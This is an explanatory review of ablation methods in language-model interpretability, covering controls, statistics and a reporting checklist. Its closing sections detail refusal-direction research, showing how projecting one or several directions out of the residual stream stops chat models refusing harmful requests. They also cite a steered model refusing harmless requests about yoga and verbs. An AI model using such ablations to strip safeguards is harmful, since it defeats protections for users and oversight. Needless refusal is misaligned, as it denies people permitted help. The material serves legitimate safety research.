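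Marshall and colleagues argue that refusal is therefore better described as an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant. They set c to the average projection on harmless prompts, then added a chosen multiple of the difference in means, so that a multiple of 0 gave the harmless average and 1 gave the harmful average. Across ten models, this made refusal depend more on the chosen multiple and less on the prompt than adding the direction alone did.

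Their evidence against projecting to zero is narrower and comes mainly from an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network. The model produced nonsense when they set the projection to zero and coherent text when they set it to the harmless average. This is consistent with zero being far from the model's normal values, and their inspection of the activations suggested that zeroing was too strong an intervention there. But Arditi and colleagues had projected to zero successfully in 13 transformers, so the constant may often be small enough to ignore.

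The affine description is also incomplete. For Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent control at settings of −0.5 and 1.5, which lie outside the range between the two averages. In preliminary tests, LEACE didn't help and often made things worse, even though it also preserves a mean.

The choice of c also affects what the ablation tests. Setting c to the overall average removes the information without favouring either behaviour. Setting it to the average for harmless prompts also removes the information, but gives every prompt a value typical of harmless ones, so a fall in refusal could come from the new value as well as from the lost information.

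Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8b on real reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated the sentiment direction, found with distributed alignment search (DAS), at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, and the logit difference fell by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both by less than 1%.

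They then ablated the direction only at the commas, which carry no sentiment themselves. Accuracy and the logit difference both fell by 18%. When they replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, accuracy fell by 19% and the logit difference by 17%. The direction therefore seems to hold most of the information at the commas that the model uses for this task. If ablating the direction had done much more damage than replacing the entire activation, the likely explanation would have been that the ablation set an unnatural value along that direction.

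### Random directions as controls

Almost any change to the stream can alter a model's output, so a researcher needs to know what removing some other direction would do. The usual control is to project out a random unit vector, which removes very little from a stream with many dimensions.

The squared projections of x onto any d perpendicular unit vectors add up to the squared length of x. A random direction is equally likely to be any of these vectors, so projecting it out removes on average 1/d of the squared length. That is 0.13% in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.012% in a model with 8,192. Projecting out a fitted direction can remove far more. In the two-dimensional example, it removed 9/25, or 36%.

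A fairer control matches the amount removed. Matching the lengths of the two vectors isn't enough, because the formula already requires both to have length 1. One option is to record how much the fitted ablation subtracts at each layer and token, then subtract the same amounts along a random direction. This changes the stream by the same distance, but it adds a new component instead of deleting an existing one. Another option is to remove a random subspace with enough dimensions. Matching a direction that holds 1% of the squared length in an 8,192-dimensional stream would take about 82 dimensions.

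A third option is a difference in means between prompt sets that differ in some unrelated way, chosen so that activations have about the same average squared projection onto it as onto the tested direction. This is a harder test because it compares the tested direction with others that carry real information. With any of these controls, researchers should draw several directions, since a single one may be unusual.

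A control task can show whether the removal was selective. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes scrubbing syntax from models trained for translation and for converting sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Performance fell only slightly afterwards on translating single words, which needs no syntax. The researchers also trained linear probes to confirm that the syntactic information was gone, but such probes would miss any nonlinear traces.

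### Clarifying questions in an 80-layer model

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied these methods to a behaviour other than refusal. Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. It answered most but responded to 42 with a clarifying question, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail.

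A linear probe on the residual stream just before the response began predicted these derails with up to 87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But a probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%. The first probe was therefore probably detecting, in part, the ambiguity of the requests, which any competent model would represent.

To test for a causal role, Jalal-Kamali split the requests into two halves and used the first to compute a direction, the difference in means at layer 40 between derails and other responses. Jalal-Kamali then projected this direction out at all 80 layers while the model answered the second half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped. The study therefore never tested a direction on the requests used to find it.

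| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Derails with no ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first split, 14 requests stopped producing derails and 2 started producing them. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Changes this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 and p < 0.00001).

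The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result didn't depend on one particular choice of requests. Jalal-Kamali also fitted directions with a regularised linear method. These separated derails from other responses about equally well on unseen requests, but the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. With 50 examples and 8,192 dimensions, many very different directions can separate the same responses.

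The random arm is less informative than it looks. The typical length of the stream at layer 40 was 12.1, so ablating a random direction would remove only about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13 there. By comparison, Jalal-Kamali shifted the stream along the fitted direction by 3, 6 or 12 in a separate experiment. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, which shows that the intervention was working. But one altered word can change all the text that follows, so different wording doesn't show that the disturbance was of comparable size.

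Fourteen derails survived across the two splits, and error in the estimated direction could explain some of them. If both estimates were equally noisy versions of one true direction, with independent errors, each would have a cosine of about √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with that direction. A component reading along the true direction would then still receive 1 − 0.82 = 18% of the signal. The surviving derails may also depend on other directions, particularly if the model asks clarifying questions for several reasons.

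Part of the drop could come from setting the projection to zero, which may have pushed it past its usual value for direct answers. Repeating the test with the projection set to its overall average would show how much of the drop comes from losing the information.

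## Controls and measurements that an ablation result needs

A drop in a score after an ablation is weak evidence on its own, because removing almost any other component might have done as much damage, or the drop might be due to chance. A few routine checks can test both explanations. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small is a good example because it includes most of these checks, and the selected heads did not pass them all. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn, using the correct intervention rather than the misplaced one from the earlier code.

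### A metric with room to move

Huang tested GPT-2 small on the copying task, which was to complete a repeated list of four words, and on an arithmetic task, which was to add two numbers between 1 and 20. The model got 199 of 200 copying prompts right and none of 200 sums.

Accuracy is not very informative at either extreme. On the sums, it can't go any lower, so every ablation would look harmless because of this floor effect. On the copying task, accuracy can fall, but only when an ablation makes some other word more likely than the right one. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 and its closest rival 0.2. If an ablation cuts the 0.6 to 0.4 and the rival stays below 0.4, the right word has lost a third of its probability but is still the model's answer. Accuracy stays the same despite the damage because of this ceiling effect.

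A model that only guesses can still score well above zero. On Li and Subramani's true-or-false logic problems, guessing gives 50%, and Gemma-2-2B got 51%. Ablating a circuit could hardly lower that score, so we can't learn anything about the circuit from the lack of a drop.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The unit is the nat, and losing 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 nats. The averages were −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for the sums, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. An ablation could raise or lower either average. Unlike the logit difference, log-probability depends on the whole vocabulary, so it also falls if an ablation makes an irrelevant word more likely.

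An ablation test needs a task that the model can do, even when the metric is continuous. The sums run from 2 to 40, and guessing evenly among those 39 numbers would score −3.66, far better than GPT-2. A change in GPT-2's score may therefore have nothing to do with addition and only reflect how likely the model is to write a number.

### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

If we rank 144 heads by their measured effects and report the effect of the top few on the same prompts, we will overstate it, because random error as well as real effects can put a head near the top. Suppose no head has any effect and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five heads would still show an average effect of about 0.11 nats, but their expected effect on new prompts would be zero.

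Huang avoided this by splitting the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head. Huang used the first half only to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the second half, the held-out set, only to test them. On the held-out set, ablating one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. This multiplies the word's probability by e^(−0.412) ≈ 0.66, a reduction of about a third.

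The 95% confidence interval was 0.353 to 0.474. Huang computed it by bootstrapping. He drew 100 prompts at random from the 100 held-out ones, allowing repeats, and recomputed the average. He did this 2,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the average depends on which prompts were in the test, but it doesn't cover other kinds of text. Bootstrapping also fails when every answer is wrong. All 200 sums were wrong, so every resample gave 0%, and the interval ran from 0.0% to 0.0%. A standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials, puts the upper limit at 1.5%.

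To check that the ranking of all 144 heads was stable, Huang ranked them separately on each half of the data. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.974, where 1 means the order is identical, so sampling noise had little influence on the order. But a faulty intervention can also give a stable ranking if its error is the same every time. Both halves also came from the same generator, so the test can't show that the heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

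### Matched controls

Huang next compared the selected heads with random sets, drawing 1,000 sets of five from the 144 heads and averaging the held-out effects in each. These averages had a mean of 0.029 nats, 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113, and none reached 0.412.

The p-value is the share of random sets that do at least as well as the selected one, with a small correction. If k of B sets do so,

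p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With k = 0 and B = 1,000, this gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The added ones prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. The smallest p-value that 1,000 draws can produce is therefore about 0.001, and more draws might have given a smaller one.

Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers. Ablating early heads might do more damage regardless of their function, because so many later components depend on their output. Huang therefore built a second control by replacing each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer, never using a head twice in one set. The control mean rose only to 0.051 nats and p was again 0.001, so depth can't explain the result.

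*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared answers from people and language models to questions about everyday situations. In gemma-4-12b, it identified heads that responded to a question's content, such as whether the object north of someone was a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to the abstract relation, such as north or south. Zeroing the content-sensitive heads weakened the match between the model's answers and people's answers much more than zeroing random heads. Zeroing the abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than zeroing random heads. Without the random control, that smaller effect might have been mistaken for evidence that the abstraction-sensitive heads were important. The heads' depth in the model could still explain the difference between the two groups.

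However, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, while the random heads came from the rest of the model, so some of the difference could come from depth. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. It would also help to match the usual size of the heads' outputs, since removing a head that writes almost nothing has little effect and is therefore a weak control.

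A control also has to remove as much of the model as the ablation under test. For each circuit, Li and Subramani drew a random set from outside it with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers, though not at the same depths. They then computed

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80% right when intact, 60% with the control ablated and 20% with the circuit ablated. Necessity is then (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. Comparing the circuit with the intact model alone would give (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75, but that figure would include damage that any removal of that size would do.

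This kind of matching fails when the circuit is too large. Based on the sizes that Li and Subramani report, one of their two methods produced circuits containing more than half of each model's MLP layers, so the rest of the model had too few to match them. Ablating a control with fewer MLP layers would do less damage, so the necessity scores for these circuits are probably too high.

Huang's 0.412 is the average effect of ablating five heads separately, not the effect of removing all five together. Huang could therefore build the controls by resampling effects already recorded, without running the model again. But one head can compensate for the loss of another, so testing a claim about a group requires ablating its heads together, with joint ablations of random groups as the control.

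### A second task

None of these tests measures specificity. To do that, Huang ablated the same five heads on the sums and calculated

specificity = drop on copying − drop on sums

The selected heads had a specificity of 0.139 nats, so the right sums also lost about 0.27 nats when the heads were ablated. The 1,000 random sets of five heads had a mean specificity of only 0.011 nats, but they varied widely, and about 77 did at least as well as the selected heads. That gives p = 0.078, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

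Huang then reran the whole experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The selected heads still mattered far more for copying than random heads did (p = 0.001). But specificity fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274, meaning that more than a quarter of random sets scored at least as high. On the smaller DistilGPT2, specificity was 0.492 nats with p = 0.001. The procedure can therefore detect specificity, but the evidence for it in GPT-2 small is weak.

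This p-value measures how unusual the selected heads are among all the heads, not whether their specificity is above zero. Adding prompts makes the estimate of each head's effect more precise but doesn't shrink the real differences between heads, so the p-value can stay large even in a very large experiment.

The sums were also a poor choice of second task, because GPT-2 small can't do them. A task that the model performs well would show whether removing the heads harms another ability.

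### How specific circuits are

Li and Subramani's specificity test used six tasks that the models could mostly do, including two-digit addition, the names task and science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts, they estimated how much every component affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They measured the effects of ablation on 200 other prompts from each task.

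The table gives averages over five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. A task's specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit. The two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimate a component's effect from gradients.

| Circuit made of | Method | Reuse (median) | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
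|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

For circuits of heads and MLP layers, even the 5.4-point gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was within about 1 point of zero.

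The gaps are small mainly because circuits for different tasks overlap. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%. Changing the discovery method would therefore usually change the circuit more than keeping EAP-IG and changing the task.

A floor effect may also have contributed to the gap of 0.7. Removing more than half of a model's MLP layers could push accuracy on any task close to zero or to chance, so ablating either of two such circuits would reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Measuring log-probability or ablating smaller circuits would help distinguish a real lack of specificity from general damage to the model.

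Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another task's. For five of the six tasks, removing these components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Few neurons were reused across prompts, so the circuits left out most of what mattered on any one prompt. A related test on the names task in Gemma-2-2B used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

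### Groups of neurons shared by related tasks

Experiments on larger models suggest that related tasks share some neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect, then ablated those neurons while the model did a different task.

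Ablating the neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the task used to select them and the task tested came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. This test is demanding because the neurons had to matter for a task that wasn't used to select them, and the control neurons from other domains were equal in number and selected in the same way. The difference was clearest for language neurons, whose ablation lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. It was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points and the difference was not statistically significant.

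The size of the drop depends heavily on the replacement value. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation, which gives each neuron its value from a version of the problem with a different answer and so pushes the model towards a mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating formal-reasoning neurons this way lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Zeroing the same neurons lowered it by 6.2 points, and mean ablation by 8.0. With both methods, the drops on tasks from other domains also shrank, to under 1 point, so ablation still affected formal tasks more.

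Selectivity also depends on the number of neurons ablated. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did 13 times as much damage within their domain as outside it, but for the top 5% the ratio was only 2.6. A study that ablates large groups could therefore miss a real division between domains.

These results are compatible with the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. Li and Subramani required a neuron to rank highly on at least half of the prompts, while Han and colleagues added up each neuron's effect over all prompts, so a neuron could qualify through large effects on a minority of them. The groups are also not sharply defined, since two tasks in the same domain shared on average only 12.9% of their selected neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

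Han and colleagues tested whether vocabulary could explain the grouping, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people. They ran their procedure on GPT-2 small, which can handle most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The procedure separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer grouping seems to require a model that can do the tasks.

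### Judging a table of scores

Published ablation tables often give percentages from very small tests. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become important when a model learns to reason step by step. They tested two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and zeroed roughly 5 to 10 heads at a time. "Reasoning heads" were those that appeared in a model's circuit for competition mathematics after this training but not before. The comparison groups were heads that appeared in the mathematics circuit only before the training and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

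In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 53.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this gain came from only four more right answers, 16 instead of 12.

| Heads zeroed | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 | 1.5B, 2024 | 1.5B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Reasoning heads | 16 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
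| Original-model heads | 16 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| TriviaQA heads | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A net gain of four problems could easily be due to chance. The evidence is strongest if the ablated model solved four problems that the intact model missed and failed none that the intact model solved. Even then, if gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Any losses would weaken the evidence further.

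The number of responses per problem also matters, because the models generate text partly at random and their scores can vary between attempts. Park and colleagues say they averaged over 4 to 64 responses per problem, but every AIME score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/30, which would rarely happen with such averages. These scores probably come from a single response to each problem.

The comparison groups make it even harder to attribute the improvement to the reasoning heads. Over both years, the 7B model solved 5 more problems with its reasoning heads removed, 4 more with the original-model heads removed and 5 more with the TriviaQA heads removed. If the improvement is real, it depends little on which of these groups was removed. The table has no results for removing random heads, so we can't tell whether removing any small group would have had the same effect.

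In the 1.5B model, removing the reasoning heads lowered every score, as Park and colleagues expected. Their main example is AIME 2024, where the score fell from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem. On AMC, another mathematics competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, but removing the original-model heads, which should have mattered less, lowered it to 53.0.

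Choosing an ablation method because it separates two groups of heads makes any separation it finds less convincing. In a pilot on AMC, Park and colleagues mean-ablated matched sets of five reasoning heads and five original-model heads, and both sets lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They took this as a sign that mean ablation was poor at telling the groups apart, and used zero ablation instead. But the two groups may in fact matter equally. They also had a sound practical reason for the switch, since a suitable reference distribution for mean ablation is hard to build when problems vary so much.

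### Reading what the model writes

Zeroing the TriviaQA heads in the 1.5B model reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. One of these, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so we can learn almost nothing from it about general knowledge or mathematics.

Even a less extreme score can count very different failures as the same. Park and colleagues describe a model that repeated the same equation endlessly. Another model, after fine-tuning, reached the correct answer of 540 but kept calculating, went wrong and never finished in the required format. An automatic grader would mark both responses wrong, although only the second model had solved the problem.

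Han and colleagues read a model's output to see whether different ablations cause different kinds of error. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when they zeroed its language neurons, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they zeroed its physical-reasoning neurons. This was a single question, and they ablated the top 5% of neurons, 50 times as many as in the main experiment, to make the errors visible. Still, the outputs are evidence that the two ablations cause different kinds of error, which accuracy alone couldn't show because both outputs contain errors.

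The safest approach is to read a random sample of responses from the intact model, the ablated model and a matched control, without knowing which one produced each response. The reader can then count how many are empty, repetitive, in the wrong format or fluent but wrong. This check also matters when measuring refusal, because incoherent text can be mistaken for a loss of refusal.

### A checklist for reporting or reviewing an ablation

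1. Name the components, the token positions and the replacement value, and test that the code changes only what it should.
2. Give the intact score, the score from guessing and the number of prompts. If the score is near a floor or ceiling, add a continuous metric.
3. Choose the components on one set of prompts and measure their effect on another.
4. Compare the effect with many random sets of the same number, type and depth, and report their spread as well as their mean.
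5. If the claim is about a group, ablate the whole group together, and do the same for the controls.
6. Run the same ablation on other tasks that the model does well.
7. Turn percentages on small tests into numbers of problems, and repeat any test in which the model generates text at random.
8. Try a second replacement value, and report the result even if the effect disappears.
9. Read a sample of the text from every condition.

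## Testing whether one direction carries refusal

Arditi and colleagues found that chat models almost stopped refusing harmful requests when they projected a single direction out of the residual stream. Refusal can therefore depend on a very small part of a model's internal state, even though chat models refuse requests for many reasons and in many different words. Later researchers reproduced the result, but they also found other directions with the same effect, and kinds of refusal that partly remain after the projection.

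### The experiment on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means. A chat model receives the user's instruction inside a template, so a few fixed tokens usually come between the instruction and the reply. The researchers computed a separate difference for each of these tokens at every layer. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and five such tokens, this gave 160 candidate directions.

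For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each type to choose the candidate direction whose removal reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model lean towards refusing harmless requests, removing it had to leave predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition is there because a direction near the output may do little more than raise the score of "I", the first word of "I cannot". Removing such a direction would block the usual words of a refusal without affecting whatever led to them. As a further check, they asked Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence with the direction removed, and it did.

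To test whether refusal depends on the chosen direction, they removed it at every layer and token while each model responded to 100 new harmful instructions. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it at the layer it came from while the model responded to 100 new harmless instructions. The selection rule had already required some success at both tests on other prompts, so the main finding is that every model had a candidate direction that could pass.

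Some candidates passed one of the conditions only narrowly. Adding the direction in Llama-3 70B gave harmless prompts average log-odds of 0.126 for starting with a refusal, equivalent to a probability of about 53%. In Llama-3 8B, the average log-odds were 7.7, which is near certainty. The chosen layers varied widely, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

### Two scores for one behaviour

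Arditi and colleagues scored each response in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies the response as safe. The two scores can disagree:

| Response to a harmful request | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines in the usual words | 1 | 1 |
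| Corrects a false premise without declining | 0 | 1 |
| Starts with a stock phrase, then complies | 1 | 0 |
| Incoherent text | Usually 0 | Usually 1 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 |

One of the paper's examples is a request for proof that the Earth is flat. With the direction removed, Llama-3 70B agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. By the refusal score alone, this response would count as a success for the ablation.

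In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Only one of the 100 responses contained a stock refusal phrase, but the classifier rated 15 safe, so at least 14 of those did not refuse in the usual words. The fall in the safety score is the stronger evidence that the model had stopped refusing, because an ablation that merely broke the model would also bring the refusal score close to zero but would leave the safety score high.

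Removing random directions usually reduces refusal much less than removing the difference in means. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested, removing random directions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 22% to 45%, while removing the difference in means raised it to 80%. The rise to 45% is surprising because removing a random direction takes so little out of the stream.

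In the sufficiency test, Gemma 7B refused ordinary requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When asked for a list of verbs, it called the request illegal and unethical.

### Side effects

To check that the effect was specific to refusal, Arditi and colleagues tested the models on six standard benchmarks with and without the direction. On five of them, which cover general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and common sense, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 2.0 on general knowledge.

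The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the chance of 13 falls would be 1 in 8,192. Models in the same family aren't independent, but noise is still unlikely to explain the consistent drop.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the kind that models refuse. One question was based on the premise that governments hide the truth about alien ships. The intact Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated model gave reasons a government might hide it. The direction therefore seems to affect how a model handles dubious premises as well as whether it refuses.

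In Llama-3 8B, zero is probably close to the usual projection for harmless requests, so setting the projection to zero is unlikely to force an unnatural value on the model. Projecting the direction out raised the model's loss on its own responses to these requests only from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting the whole difference in means, at every token but at only one layer, raised the loss to 0.441, probably because it pushes the projection well past its usual value.

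### The effect of a system prompt

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The default one for Llama-2 tells the model at length to avoid harmful content. Including it greatly weakened the effect of removing the direction, as the results on 159 harmful requests show:

| Model, with the direction removed | Requests answered, no system prompt | Requests answered, default system prompt |
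|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |

The difference could have come from the wording of the prompts, since Qwen's default prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 7B the Llama-2 prompt, it still answered 75.5% of the requests. They also tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models. Llama-2 answered 30% of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points across prompts, while Qwen answered 77%, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

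Llama-2 models can apparently refuse because the system prompt tells them to, using information that the projection doesn't remove. Alternatively, the system prompt may shift the direction. Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction from prompts without the system prompt, so an estimate made with the system prompt included might have worked better.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but they caution that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. Comparing their harmful and harmless prompts can't show which, because the two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Nearly all of the harmful prompts led to refusal, and nearly all of the harmless ones didn't.

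Arditi and colleagues found a clue to the direction's meaning in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Activations in these models lined up with the chat model's direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues infer that the direction exists before safety training, which then connects it to refusal. Kissane and colleagues later found that base models refuse fairly often, so the direction could already have been connected to refusal. If base models never refused, the result would suggest that the direction's meaning is closer to harm.

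Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by examining a model's mistakes, both the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, including the template's closing tokens, these requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so accepted harmful requests sat among accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the requests grouped by whether they were harmful, regardless of the model's response.

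They computed a difference-in-means direction at each of the two tokens, and adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

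The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries more than a tendency to decline, because a tendency to decline would favour "No". The evidence from the refusal direction is weaker because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the paper's summary, "No" also counted as a refusal word in this test. The refusal direction may therefore have pushed the model towards "No" whether or not it changed the model's assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may be fairly shallow, acting mainly by making the model produce words of refusal.

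Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by behaviour. These directions are therefore probably closer to a decision to refuse than to a judgement of harm. One of Arditi and colleagues' examples fits this reading, since removing the direction did not change which of five requests Llama-3 8B classed as acceptable, though the reasons it gave no longer made sense.

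### Many directions with the same effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of averaging to search for refusal directions. They optimised for three properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, removing it makes the model answer requests it had refused, and removing it leaves responses to harmless requests unchanged.

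In seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, projecting out the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Projecting out the optimised direction lowered it by 3.1 points on average, and the drop was smaller in every model. So much of the harm to truthfulness came from a part of the difference in means that doesn't need to be removed to stop refusal. Accuracy still fell in all seven models with the optimised direction, which may be because the search for it was imperfect or because refusal and truthfulness overlap.

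They then searched for cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all directions made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors. With two perpendicular basis vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions affected refusal, although the weakest directions had much less effect as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones of more dimensions than smaller ones.

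Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. A cone alone doesn't show this. Suppose a harmful prompt puts (3, 3) into two channels of the residual stream, a harmless prompt puts (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two channels add up to more than 4. The harmful prompt's total is 6, so the model refuses it. The two axes and the directions between them all pass the necessity test:

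| Direction removed | What remains | Total | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | No |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | No |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, −0.36) | 0.12 | No |

Adding 5 units of any of these directions to the harmless prompt also produces a refusal. The directions fill a two-dimensional cone, but the model has only one mechanism, which compares a single total with a single threshold.

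### Orthogonal directions that influence each other

Two directions are orthogonal if they are perpendicular. Removing one then leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point in the model. If r·v = 0, then

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

Orthogonal directions may still depend on each other in later layers, which the equation does not cover. If a later component reads r and writes to v, removing r also weakens v from that point on.

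Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether one direction carries refusal by searching for a second refusal direction, orthogonal to the difference in means. Using 128 harmful instructions, they removed each direction in turn and measured how closely the activations at the last token lined up with the other. Removing either direction made the activations line up less closely with the other in later layers.

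They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to the search, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each reduced refusal more than a random direction did, though each new direction had a smaller effect than the one before.

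When several of these directions were removed together from Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction reduced refusal further. Removing four or more reduced it further than removing the difference in means did. Removing differences in means from several layers together gave no similar gain, so the new directions capture something that the differences in means do not.

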